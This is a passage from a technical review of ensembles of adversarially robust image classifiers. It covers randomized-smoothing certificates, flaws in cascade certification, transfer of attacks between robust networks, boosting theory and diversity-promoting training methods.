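The model can reproduce the three CIFAR-10 gains at $\sigma = 0.5$ only if the correlation is about 0.65 for Gaussian members, 0.86 for Consistency and 0.93 for SmoothAdv. Horváth and colleagues measured the correlation for 50 small networks with Gaussian training at $\sigma = 0.25$. The effects of the noise had a median correlation of about 0.82 between networks. The networks' scores on the clean image, which vary with the random seed, were almost uncorrelated.

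In the two-class model, a correlation of 0.82 would let 50 members enlarge the radius by 10%. The radius of these networks actually grew by 19%, from 0.434 to 0.517, so the model accounts for only about half of the increase. This may be because a single median hides large differences between images, or because with ten classes the noise can push different members toward different wrong answers. The values of 0.65, 0.86 and 0.93 are therefore rough summaries of the gains, not estimates of what a direct measurement would find. Higher correlation among SmoothAdv members is still a plausible explanation and fits the narrower angles between the worst perturbations of more robust networks, but the correlation of 0.82 was measured only for networks with Gaussian training.

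### The sampling ceiling and the members' mistakes

The ceiling on certified radii could make strong members appear to gain less. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it is about 1.9, and an image whose radius has already reached it can't improve. Horváth and colleagues gave a single network ten times as many noisy copies, which costs as much computation as running ten members and raises the ceiling to about 2.2:

| Training | One member, 100,000 copies | One member, 1,000,000 copies | Ten members, 100,000 copies |
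|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |

For Consistency training, the extra copies raised the average radius almost as much as nine extra members did. Most of this increase came from images whose radius had been at the ceiling. With the extra copies, 14.6% had a certified radius of 2.0 or more, which 100,000 copies can never certify, compared with only 3.8% for Gaussian training. The ceiling therefore hides some of the stronger ensemble's potential gain.

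The ceiling can't explain the results at radius 1.0, though, where ensembles gained 7.8 points with Gaussian members and 2.6 with Consistency members. A radius of 1.0 requires the right class to win on 97.7% of noisy copies, and 100,000 copies are enough to establish that. The extra copies raised the single members' certified accuracy at this radius by only 0.4 points for either training method.

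Another possible explanation is that averaging can't correct a wrong answer when the members' average margin is negative. Reducing the noise then only makes the wrong answer more certain. For example, suppose two members have margins of +1 and −2, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The first has a certified radius of $\sigma$ and the second has none, so their average radius is $0.5\sigma$. Their ensemble has an average margin of −0.5, so its radius is zero.

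Even when the average margin is positive, disagreement about the clean image can make the ensemble's radius smaller than its members' average. With margins of +2 and −1, the members' radii average $\sigma$, while the ensemble's radius is about $0.52\sigma$ if the noise correlation is 0.82. This is a reason for caution about the same paper's larger prediction that 50 members would raise the expected radius on an example image by 191%. That calculation counts variation between training runs as part of the variance that averaging removes, but a trained network's clean score is fixed and doesn't vary with the noise added during certification.

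Images that every member gets wrong reduce the gain in certified accuracy, but not the percentage increase in average radius, because their radius counts as zero both before and after ensembling. Such images do seem to matter for SmoothAdv. At radius zero and $\sigma = 0.5$, a single SmoothAdv member was right on 52.6% of images and the ensemble on 52.4%, so averaging produced no net gain. On the same measure, ensembling added 1.8 percentage points for Consistency members and 3.2 for Gaussian members.

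### What an average radius hides

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field has relied on the wrong summary of robustness. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that labels every image "frog" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Noise never changes its answer, so its certified radius on the frogs is the maximum, $3.8\sigma$. Its average radius is therefore about $0.38\sigma$, which grows without limit as the noise level $\sigma$ increases.

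The average radius also rises far more when a network improves on easy images than when it improves on hard ones. At $\sigma = 0.5$, raising the right class's probability from 60% to 70% adds 0.14 to an image's radius, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher average radii consistently made networks less robust on hard images. They could match the best published average on CIFAR-10 with tricks such as discarding hard images from training.

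Whether SmoothAdv members are "more robust" than Gaussian members depends on the measure. At $\sigma = 0.5$, their average certified radius is much larger, but their certified accuracy at radius zero is 13 percentage points lower. When they are combined in an ensemble, many images are already near the maximum certifiable radius and many others are already misclassified. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is therefore a safer basis for comparing gains than average radius, and Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of the correct class's probability under noise.

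The formula for the radius may also favour ensembles of weak members. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ treats all other classes as a single rival with probability $1-p$, so it certifies nothing when $p$ is 1/2 or less. A more exact formula uses the runner-up's own probability $q$:

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$$

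If the right class wins 45% of the time and the runner-up 10%, the first formula certifies nothing and the second certifies $0.58\sigma$. If an ensemble lifts $p$ from 45% to 55% on such an image, the first formula makes it look as if the single member had no robustness, though it already had some. It is unknown how much of the Gaussian members' gain comes from images like this.

### Members whose gradients differ

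The variance formula treats the correlation between members as given. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, relate an ensemble's robustness to its members' gradients, which training can change. At the original image, let $\bar m$ be the members' average margin between the true class and a given wrong class, and let $\bar g$ be the average of the margins' gradients. Let $\beta$ be a limit on how quickly the gradients can change from place to place. An ensemble with equal weights resists every perturbation shorter than $r$ if, for every wrong class,

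$$\|\bar g\| \ \le\ \frac{\bar m}{r} - \beta r$$

It can't do so unless

$$\|\bar g\| \ \le\ \frac{\bar m}{r} + \beta r$$

Confident members help by making $\bar m$ larger, and members whose gradients point in different directions help by making $\bar g$ shorter, since their gradients partly cancel.

If the scores are linear, $\beta$ is zero, the two conditions coincide, and the radius is exactly $\bar m / \|\bar g\|$. Suppose $N$ members have the same margin and gradients of the same length $g$, with a cosine of $c$ between each pair. Then

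$$\|\bar g\|^2 = g^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}$$

and the ensemble's radius is a single member's multiplied by $\sqrt{N/(1+(N-1)c)}$. For three members, this factor is 1.46 when $c = 0.2$, 1.22 when $c = 0.5$ and 1.04 when $c = 0.9$.

This is the factor from the variance formula with $c$ in place of $\zeta$. In the linear case, only the component of the noise along a member's gradient changes its margin, so the correlation between two members' noise effects equals the cosine between their gradients. Members that react alike to noise are therefore also hurt by the same perturbation direction in this setting, and vice versa.

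For real networks, the conditions can guide training but can't provide a usable certificate. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing limits $\beta$ to $2/\sigma^2$. Because their margins can't exceed 1, the first condition can't hold beyond a radius of $\sigma/\sqrt2$, or 0.35 at $\sigma = 0.5$. They certify their ensembles with ordinary randomized smoothing instead.

Their Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT) adds two penalties for every pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. One is the length of the sum of the two members' margin gradients, which is small if the gradients are short or point in opposite directions. The other grows as the members' margins over their runner-up classes shrink. With three members on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was:

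| Members | Radius | One network | Plain averaging | Averaging with DRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 23.1% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.0 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 39.5% |
| Gaussian | 1.5 | 13.6% | 15.9% | 24.9% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |

At radius 1.0, plain averaging added 6.1 points for Gaussian members and 1.4 for the more robust SmoothAdv members, removing 8% and 2% of their failures. At radius 1.5 in the same experiment, it added 2.3 points for both and removed about 3% of failures in each case, so the more robust members did not gain less. Yang and colleagues describe the gains from plain averaging as usually under 2 points, but their own Gaussian ensemble gained about 4 to 6 points at every radius tested from 0.25 to 1.0.

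DRT enlarged all four gains, but they were still larger with Gaussian members than with SmoothAdv members. The Gaussian ensemble was now about 11 points ahead of a single network at both radii, and the SmoothAdv ensemble was 4.7 and 8.4 points ahead. Not all of this gain can be credited to combining members, because DRT's penalties also favour larger margins and shorter gradients within each member. A member trained with DRT may therefore be more robust on its own than the network in the comparison. Isolating the gain from combining would require certifying the DRT members individually.

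On ImageNet, the DRT ensemble had higher certified accuracy at large radii but classified fewer images correctly at radius zero. For Gaussian members, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 19.6% for one network, 21.6% with plain averaging and 24.2% with DRT. At radius zero, the figures were 57.2%, 58.2% and 52.2%.

### A certified ensemble from 2026

The CEAR ensemble of Sadig and colleagues also gains most at large radii. One variant combines the members with a geometric mean. At $\sigma = 0.5$, its certified accuracy compares with that of a single smoothed network as follows:

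| Radius | Single network | CEAR variant | Absolute gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 94% | 2 points | 25% |
| 1.0 | 77% | 85% | 8 points | 35% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 55% | 16 points | 26% |

The ensemble removes about a quarter of the failures at both radius 0.5 and radius 1.5, although the absolute gain is eight times as large at 1.5. The gain is smaller at 0.5 because there were fewer failures to remove. The table covers the same classifiers at every radius, so it doesn't show how an ensemble of more robust members would perform. The figures are also whole percentages, which makes the 2-point gain at radius 0.5 imprecise.

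The best way to combine the members also depends on the radius. A majority-vote variant certified 35% of images at radius 1.75, compared with 25% for the geometric mean and 18% for the single network. At radius 0.75, it certified 83%, less than the single network's 86%. Sadig and colleagues conclude that geometric averaging works best while predictions under noise remain concentrated, and that a robust weighting of the members becomes the better choice as uncertainty grows.

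### Reusing the members' own certificates

Smoothing an ensemble requires running every member on thousands of noisy copies of each input. Reusing the members' existing certificates takes less computation. A cascade does this by running certified classifiers in a fixed order until one returns an answer with a certificate. It outputs that answer and uses the member's certificate as the certificate for the whole cascade.

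*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a cascade's certificates can be wrong even when every member's certificates are correct. Suppose member A answers "cat" to the frog picture but can't certify it, while member B certifies "frog". The cascade returns "frog" with a certificate. An attacker then moves the picture, within the certified distance, to a point where A can certify "cat". The cascade now returns "cat", which breaks its certificate, although neither member changed its answer or broke its own guarantee.

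The fault is easy to exploit. Mangal and colleagues built an attack that succeeded on up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% was only 11% accurate under their attack. In almost all their experiments, the cascade's accuracy under attack was below the certified accuracy of its best single member. Earlier reports of certified gains from cascades are therefore not evidence that combining robust classifiers helps.

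A vote can reuse certificates safely if it allows for the worst case, in which every member without a certificate switches to the runner-up class. With three members, the vote then has a valid certificate whenever two of them certify the same class. Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 images and three members that are each right and certified on 50:

| Images | Members right and certified |
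|---|---|
| 1–25 | A and C |
| 26–50 | A and B |
| 51–75 | B and C |
| 76–100 | none |

The vote is right and certified on 75 images, the most that three members that each certify 50 images can achieve, because each success requires two of them. If all three certify the same 50 images, the vote gains nothing. If each certifies a different third of the images, the vote certifies none. The members therefore need to certify sets of images that differ but partly overlap.

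*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) tested the same approach of certifying members one at a time. The approach worked fairly well for ensembles that answer only when all members agree, since one certified member is then enough to block an attack. For majority votes with many members, it was "almost useless". It certifies a vote only when more than half the members have their own certificates for the same input, even though an attacker would have to fool more than half of them with a single perturbation. Suppose each of three members can be fooled on every input, but no single perturbation fools two of them. The vote's certified accuracy is then zero, although no attack on it can succeed.

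## Finding out why robust classifiers fail together

Combining robust classifiers by voting or averaging adds little robustness, mainly because one perturbation often fools several of them at once. This could happen for at least three reasons. Robust training may remove the fragile features on which networks could differ. An attacker's changes may make some pictures unreadable for any classifier. And the members of most ensembles share the same training data, architecture and training method. A different training recipe could help with the third problem, but not with unreadable pictures.

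### Fewer features to differ on

A feature is a pattern in the input that a network uses to tell classes apart. Some features predict the class well on ordinary pictures but are fragile, meaning that a small perturbation can change them a lot. A standard network can use both fragile and robust features, so two networks may rely on different fragile ones. Adversarial training discourages the use of fragile features, which leaves networks fewer features to choose from. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that robust features are also more universal, that is, shared by more networks.

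If so, two networks should work more alike internally as both become more robust. Researchers usually check this at the last layer before the output, whose activations they call the network's representation of the input. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks' activations vary across a set of pictures.

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) argues that such scores overestimate similarity when they are computed on ordinary pictures. Suppose one network recognizes cats by their ears and another by their tails. Ears and tails appear in the same pictures, so both networks respond to those pictures and get a high score. To avoid this, Jones and colleagues build pictures that contain only what one network uses. For example, they might change a picture of a toucan step by step until the tail-detecting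 network represents it as it represents a certain cat. The result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear-detecting network doesn't respond to it.

Across nine kinds of network trained on ImageNet, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary pictures and was much lower on these "inverted" ones, which Jones, summarizing the work, calls a better index of similarity. But the networks became more similar as they became more robust, even when their architectures differed.

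Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, proposed nearly the same test at the same time. They started from random noise and adjusted it until one network represented it almost exactly as it represented a real picture. Then they checked whether a second network, which differed only in its random start, also represented the two alike. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

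| | Two standard networks | Two adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on ordinary pictures | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on constructed pictures | 0.56–0.61 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Same answer on constructed pictures | 35–52% | 89–90% |
| Similarity on constructed pictures chosen to separate the two | 0.06–0.09 | 0.08–0.10 |

Each range covers the two choices of which network goes first. The robust pair is much more alike on the constructed pictures, but ordinary CKA does not detect this. For the last row, Nanda and colleagues searched for inputs that the first network represents as unchanged but the second represents very differently, and found them for both robust and standard pairs. These inputs start out as noise, so they are far outside an attacker's usual limit. Still, two robust networks that are very similar on typical inputs can differ greatly on the worst ones.

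*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and two more data sets. On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness. For ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four correlated significantly with robustness. For inverted pictures, similarity rose with robustness on all three data sets.

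They also compared the networks' answers, which are closer to what a vote uses. On ordinary pictures, agreement between networks fell as robustness rose. This may not count against the hypothesis, because the robust networks were also less accurate, which leaves more room to disagree. For example, two of the standard ImageNet networks are right on 76% and 77% of pictures, so they must agree on at least 53%. Their most robust versions are right on 63% and 67%, which lowers that minimum to 30%. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement rose relative to the possible range, though they consider the bottom of that range unrealistic.

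Much of the disagreement seems to arise in the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer. Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer in their most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on each network's representation. The retrained networks agreed more often than the originals, and more often than standard networks, even though they were less accurate than before. Pairs that included one small network were the exception. So robust networks may have more in common than their answers suggest.

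None of this determines how much robustness an ensemble gains. Two networks can disagree on many unperturbed pictures and still be fooled by the same perturbation on all the others. Conversely, networks with similar representations can draw their class boundaries in different places, so that a perturbation that fools one narrowly fails to fool the other. The direct test is to perturb pictures and record which members classify each one correctly. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this for pairs, sorting the pictures into four groups: both members right, only the first right, only the second right, or both wrong.

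### Transfer between robust networks

Some of the earliest figures come from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an influential paper on adversarial training. They tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on pictures perturbed in seven steps to fool various networks:

| Network the perturbations were made for | Accuracy of the robust network |
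|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 87.3% |
| A copy with standard training | 86.0% |
| An independently trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 50.0% |

The direct attack lowers accuracy by 37.3 points. Perturbations made for the robust copy lower it by 23.1 points, or 62% as much, and those made for the standard copy lower it by only 1.3 points.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the same pattern on ImageNet with much stronger networks and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Their most robust single target was Swin-L, which a white-box attack fooled on 26% of pictures. One transfer attack fooled it on 8.2% when the perturbations came from a robust network and on 0.5% when they came from a standard one. A stronger attack, which combines several source networks and adjusts their weights using the target's responses, fooled it on 12.6% with robust sources and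 1.3% with standard ones. Against an undefended target, the first attack instead worked better with a standard source, succeeding on 49% of pictures compared with 18% for a robust source.

So robust networks share weaknesses that perturbations made on standard networks mostly miss. But this doesn't show that two robust networks share a larger fraction of their failures than two standard ones do. On Swin-L, the better attack with robust sources achieved about half the success of a white-box attack. With standard sources, the same attack fooled the undefended target on 81% of pictures, which is at least 81% of a white-box attack's success, since that can't exceed 100%. By this crude measure, the standard networks overlap more. The comparison is confounded because the targets had different architectures and the attack used different sets of source networks.

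A more even comparison comes from Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*. They took 36 network designs, each with standard and with adversarial training. For the main test they perturbed ImageNet pictures to fool four small networks and ran eight larger ones on the results. The larger networks' average accuracy was:

| Source of the perturbations | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
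|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarial perturbations transfer best between two adversarially trained networks. These networks also make more errors on clean pictures, misclassifying about a third of them, but that doesn't explain the stronger transfer. When the perturbations came from a network trained the same way as the target, robust targets kept about a fifth of their clean accuracy, while standard targets kept at least a third of theirs, however high or low it was.

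The main problem with this experiment is the size of the perturbations. Awad and colleagues trained the robust networks against changes of up to 2/255 and then attacked them with changes of up to 16/255. A direct attack at 5/255 reduced these networks' accuracy to about 13% or less, so at 16/255 they had almost no robustness. Results from such large perturbations may not hold for members that still resist attacks on half of all pictures.

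Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the robustness of the source network in small steps. Their attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the second network gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. This makes the results useful for studying majority votes, where it matters whether fooled members pick the same wrong class. Perturbations from a standard source almost never worked on adversarially trained networks, and success increased substantially with the robustness of the source. Against standard networks, slightly robust sources worked best. For one standard target, the success rate was 40% with a standard source, 79% with a slightly robust one and 62% with a more robust one. Here too, the perturbations were larger than those the robust targets had trained against.

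However, Madry and colleagues report that transfer weakened when they enlarged the networks or trained them against stronger attacks. Some weakening is expected, because a more robust target has fewer failures of any kind. But they also found that the gradients of the source and target networks became less correlated as the networks grew, which the drop in failures doesn't explain.

### Why transfer tests understate the overlap

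In most of these experiments, the attacker made the perturbations without using the second network. A white-box attack on the whole ensemble is much more effective. In the test by Madry and colleagues, perturbations made for one robust network did 62% as much damage to another. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks jointly, the pair failed 95% as often as one network alone.

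The linear case from the analysis of certified radii gives a rough idea why. Suppose two equal members have gradients with a cosine of 0.5, which is close to what Devvrit and colleagues measured between the worst perturbations of two TRADES networks. The shortest perturbation that fools their average is then only 1.15 times as long as the shortest one that fools a single member. Averaging therefore protects additional pictures only where fooling one member already took nearly the whole allowance. Even if the gradients were unrelated, the factor would be only 1.41.

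This would also explain why undefended networks gain nothing from being combined, although they may rely on different fragile features. Suppose an attacker can fool each network with a tenth of the allowed perturbation. Fooling two with unrelated gradients then takes 14% of the allowed perturbation. For $N$ such networks, the required perturbation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so the attacker would need the full amount only against 100 of them. Differences between members therefore help only if each member is already fairly hard to fool.

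If that is right, the fragile features lost in robust training never gave much protection against a joint attack. Their loss could still matter between moderate and high robustness, where differences between networks do help. Testing this would require attacking pairs of networks jointly at several levels of robustness, with the same architecture and perturbation limit throughout, and recording how often a single perturbation fools both, which none of these transfer studies did.

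### Pictures that people misread too

Some shared failures may come from the pictures themselves. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificially generated pictures. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of the training data. Their best network reached 73.7% robust accuracy at the usual limit on perturbation size. The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect training pictures.

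To see what might cause this ceiling, they took the 2,629 test pictures on which their best network failed and showed the perturbed versions to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. On average, the people classified about 64% of these correctly. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

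Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed picture as valid if at least two of the four raters identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognizable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the perturbation had made the picture look like another class, and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer as the network.

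The estimate is rough because all three people belonged to the research team, and three is too few to generalize from. The human ceiling could also be lower than 90%, because the attack was designed to fool the network, and a search for perturbations that fool people might find more of them.

An invalid picture will probably fool every good classifier, so it is a shared failure that no choice of members can avoid. The 727 pictures make up 7.3% of the test set. If every member fails on these, the ensemble's risk can't go below 7.3%, which limits the relative gain:

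| Members' adversarial risk | Share of their failures on invalid pictures | Largest possible relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 13% | 87% |
| 46% | 16% | 84% |
| 26.3% (the best network) | 28% | 72% |
| 10% | 73% | 27% |

A hard core of fixed size would eventually make the relative gain fall, as in the earlier shared-error calculation, but it explains very little of what experiments have found so far. Averaging three TRADES networks gave a relative gain of 5%. Leaving out the invalid pictures would raise that to only 6%, so 94% of the failures on pictures that people can still read would remain.

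Unreadable pictures and the loss of fragile features may be connected. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that perturbations made for a robust network fool people more easily. A network that relies on the features people use is hard to fool without changing what the picture seems to show. So as networks become more robust, people should share more of their remaining failures. Repeating the human test on networks of different robustness would check this, and recomputing each ensemble's gain without the invalid pictures would show how much those pictures affect it.

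### The same architecture, data and training method

Members may also fail together because they were built in the same way. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how similar networks are by how well attacks transfer between them. For each pair among 69 ImageNet networks, they took the pictures that both classified correctly, perturbed them to fool one network, and counted how often the other was fooled too, in both directions. All the networks had accuracies between 79% and 83%, so differences in accuracy can't have had much effect on the results.

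They then related the similarity scores to 13 design choices. The basic type of architecture mattered most. The main types were convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and transformers, which compare different parts of the picture with each other. The design of the first layer also had a large effect. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the ranking might be different for robust ones.

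The experiment by Awad and colleagues suggests that architecture matters for robust networks too. The target's accuracy was 9% when the source and target were both adversarially trained convolutional networks, and 12% when both were adversarially trained transformers. The overall average of 13.2% implies that accuracy was about 22% when one was a convolutional network and the other a transformer. Using a different architecture roughly doubled the share of pictures classified correctly, but the perturbations still caused errors on most of them.

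The best evidence about training methods comes from two trios of networks that Devvrit and colleagues tested. The networks were almost equally robust, but the trio trained by different methods gained six times as much from voting as the trio trained with TRADES. All six networks had adversarial training, and both trios faced the same test pictures, so neither adversarial training itself nor unreadable pictures can explain the difference. Much of the overlap in robust networks' failures must therefore come from training them the same way, at least at this level of robustness.

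Adding a standard network to a robust one also creates variety, but it can leave the ensemble vulnerable to transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested such an ensemble, which ranked second among their nine defended models against white-box attacks. Several transfer attacks that used standard networks as sources fooled it more often than they fooled much weaker models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the standard member made these attacks succeed.

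The effect of common training data is harder to isolate. Klabunde and colleagues found that the link between robustness and similarity depends on the data set, but they only compared networks trained on the same data set. A clean test would be to train robust members on separate halves of a data set and compare their shared failures with those of members trained on the same half. Both groups would use halves because training on less data makes every member weaker.

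Kim, Garg and colleagues found that better language models also make errors that are more alike, even without adversarial training. This could be because their training text overlaps, or because some questions have one especially plausible wrong option.

However, voting does not necessarily become less useful when classifiers' wrong answers are more similar. In Althoubi's experiments, the reasoning models' errors were more alike but also rarer, so the relative gain from voting did not fall. The same could be true of robust classifiers.

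The language-model results also don't directly measure vulnerability to attacks, because every model answered the same fixed questions and nobody searched for a wording that would mislead several models at once. Two models that make the same mistakes on ordinary questions might need different misleading wordings on the questions they normally get right, in which case a vote that included both would be harder to attack than either one alone. The same wording might also mislead two models that have few errors in common.

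## Training members to cover each other's failures

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't specifically train a network to resist the perturbations that fool the other members of its ensemble. If this is why robust classifiers fail on the same inputs, training the members jointly should increase the robustness gained from ensembling them.

### Boosting a learner that is robust on few inputs

In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) start from a learner whose classifiers are each robust on only a small share $\beta$ of inputs, such as 10%. They prove that enough of these classifiers can form an ensemble that is robust on 90% of inputs, or on any other share short of 100%. The proof assumes that a perfectly robust classifier exists and that each member rarely errs on clean inputs.

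The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the first member on ordinary examples.
2. Drop the examples on which it is robust, and train the second member on the rest.
3. Repeat, always training on examples where no earlier member is robust.
4. To classify an input, run the members in order. A member answers only if it assigns the same class to every input from which the attacker could have started. Otherwise it abstains, and the next member takes over.

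Suppose the attacker can move a picture by a distance $\gamma$, and moves a frog picture $x$ to $z$. Each member checks all pictures within $\gamma$ of $z$, including $x$, so a member that answers must give the same answer as on the clean picture. The attacker can make a member abstain but can't change its answer.

To rule out abstaining as well, a member must assign the same label to every picture within $2\gamma$ of $x$, because a picture within $\gamma$ of $z$ can be that far from $x$. Each member therefore has to be robust to perturbations twice as large as those applied to the ensemble.

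Each new member is robust on at least a share $\beta$ of the inputs that its predecessors left uncovered. After $T$ members, at most $(1-\beta)^T$ of inputs have no robust member. If each member's ordinary error on its own training mix is at most $e$, the ensemble's adversarial risk is at most

$$\frac{e}{\beta} + (1-\beta)^T$$

With $\beta = 10\%$, 30 members get the risk below 10% if each has an ordinary error of at most 0.5%. The first term is then 5% and the second is 4.2%.

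This design resembles the cascades that Mangal and colleagues broke. Their attack moved a picture to a point where an early member could certify a wrong answer. It can work here only if that member also misclassifies the clean picture, and the term $e/\beta$ accounts for those cases.

Ignoring ordinary errors, the share of inputs without a robust member is at most:

| $\beta$ | One member | Three members | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
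|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 72.9% | 17.1 points | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5 points | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 points | 99% |

As with independent errors, stronger members gain relatively more. So no general law makes the relative gain shrink as members become more robust.

### Why the members need a double margin

When $\beta$ is above one half, the classifiers only need to be robust up to the attacker's actual limit for boosting to work. They are then weak learners in the ordinary sense, with adversarial risk in place of ordinary error, so standard boosting applies. Blum and colleagues show that when $\beta$ is one half or below, boosting classifiers with only this much robustness can fail completely.

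Their counterexample amounts to an endless supply of pairs of pictures, one of a frog and one of a dog. In each pair, an attacker can turn either picture into the same blur. Only one picture of each pair occurs, and the blur should get that picture's label. A learner that labels every clean picture correctly and flips a coin for every blur is robust on half the inputs. But seeing some pairs reveals nothing about the others, so no algorithm can do better than a coin flip on pairs it hasn't seen, and boosting can't make the learner more robust on them.

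The doubled requirement excludes the coin-flipper. The frog and the dog are within twice the attacker's reach of each other and get different labels, so the coin-flipper is not robust at that distance on any input. The requirement is also not too strict, because Blum and colleagues prove that any strongly robust two-class learner can be converted into one that is robust at the doubled distance on nearly half of inputs.

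The members here can be fooled on most inputs, as long as they are accurate on clean inputs and abstain when they might be fooled. Schapire's weak rules, by contrast, must do better than chance.

### From the theorem to real networks

Current networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested an adversarially trained ensemble of three small networks that misclassified 23% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. At a perturbation limit of 0.06, about twice the usual one, it classified 17% correctly. Taking these figures as rough values for a member's $e$ and $\beta$ puts $e/\beta$ above 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

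The answering rule also requires proof that a member's answer is constant over a whole region. Montasser (2023) argues in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that any efficient method of robust learning will need efficient certification of this kind.

The most important assumption for ensembles is that the learner is robust on a share $\beta$ of any training mix, even one made up entirely of pictures on which all earlier members failed. If robust networks fail on the same pictures whatever mix they are trained on, the second member makes no progress. Blum and colleagues call this progress crucial and leave it to experiments to test whether adversarial training achieves it.

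Montasser tried the algorithm on linear classifiers, whose robust accuracy is easy to compute exactly, using the task of telling odd from even handwritten digits. When the attacker could move an image by a distance of 0.5, two rounds of boosting raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 80.1%. At a distance of 1.0, it rose from 48.1% to 70.1%. Boosting removed 24% of the robust errors in the first case and 42% in the second, so the case with lower initial accuracy gained more in both percentage points and share of errors removed. However, the two cases use the same learner against attackers of different strength, so they don't test whether better members gain less.

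### A theorem about two networks

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, prove a result closer to the ensembles that people build. They show that two networks, combined by averaging their scores or taking the higher score for each class, have a lower expected error than a single network on "ambiguous pairs", which are examples from different classes that lie very close together. The proof covers only these pairs.

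The theorem applies to plain networks of fully connected layers and makes two main assumptions:

- The gradient of a network's loss changes only slowly from place to place, and a quantity computed from its weights is bounded. Adversarial training tends to produce the slow change.
- With probability at least 42.5%, a network classifies one example of an ambiguous pair correctly and with a high score, and wrongly gives its neighbour the same class with a lower score. The remaining classes get small scores.

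The theorem is weak evidence about attacks because, like the disagreement bounds of Theisen and colleagues, it covers only fixed examples. It also averages over all networks that meet its conditions, so it doesn't describe two particular networks that went through the same training. Nor does it give a minimum size for the improvement.

Deng and Mu used the theorem to design a training method, iGAT, which perturbs pictures to fool the whole ensemble and then divides them among the members. Each picture tends to go to a member that already does relatively well on it. They added iGAT to four existing methods, using ensembles of eight members. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, one ensemble's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 40.4%, and the other three improved by less than 2 points.

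How the pictures were divided among members clearly affected robust accuracy. In the ensemble that improved most, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.3% with this rule, 42.6% when pictures went to random members, and 41.3% when each went to the member that did worst on it. Specialization seems to help, as it does in the boosting algorithm.

### What each training method changes

Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) changes the members' outputs. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, let members agree on the right class but push them to disagree about which wrong classes are most likely. For a picture with true class $y$, $K$ members minimize

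$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log F^k_y \;-\; a\,H(\bar F) \;-\; b\,\log\det\left(M^\top M\right)$$

Here $F^k_y$ is member $k$'s probability for the right class, $\bar F$ is the members' average output, and $H$ is its entropy, which is highest when all classes get equal probability. Each column of $M$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if these columns are perpendicular and 0 if two are the same. With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each member its own three wrong classes. A perturbation that pushes one member toward "cat" might then push another toward "ship".

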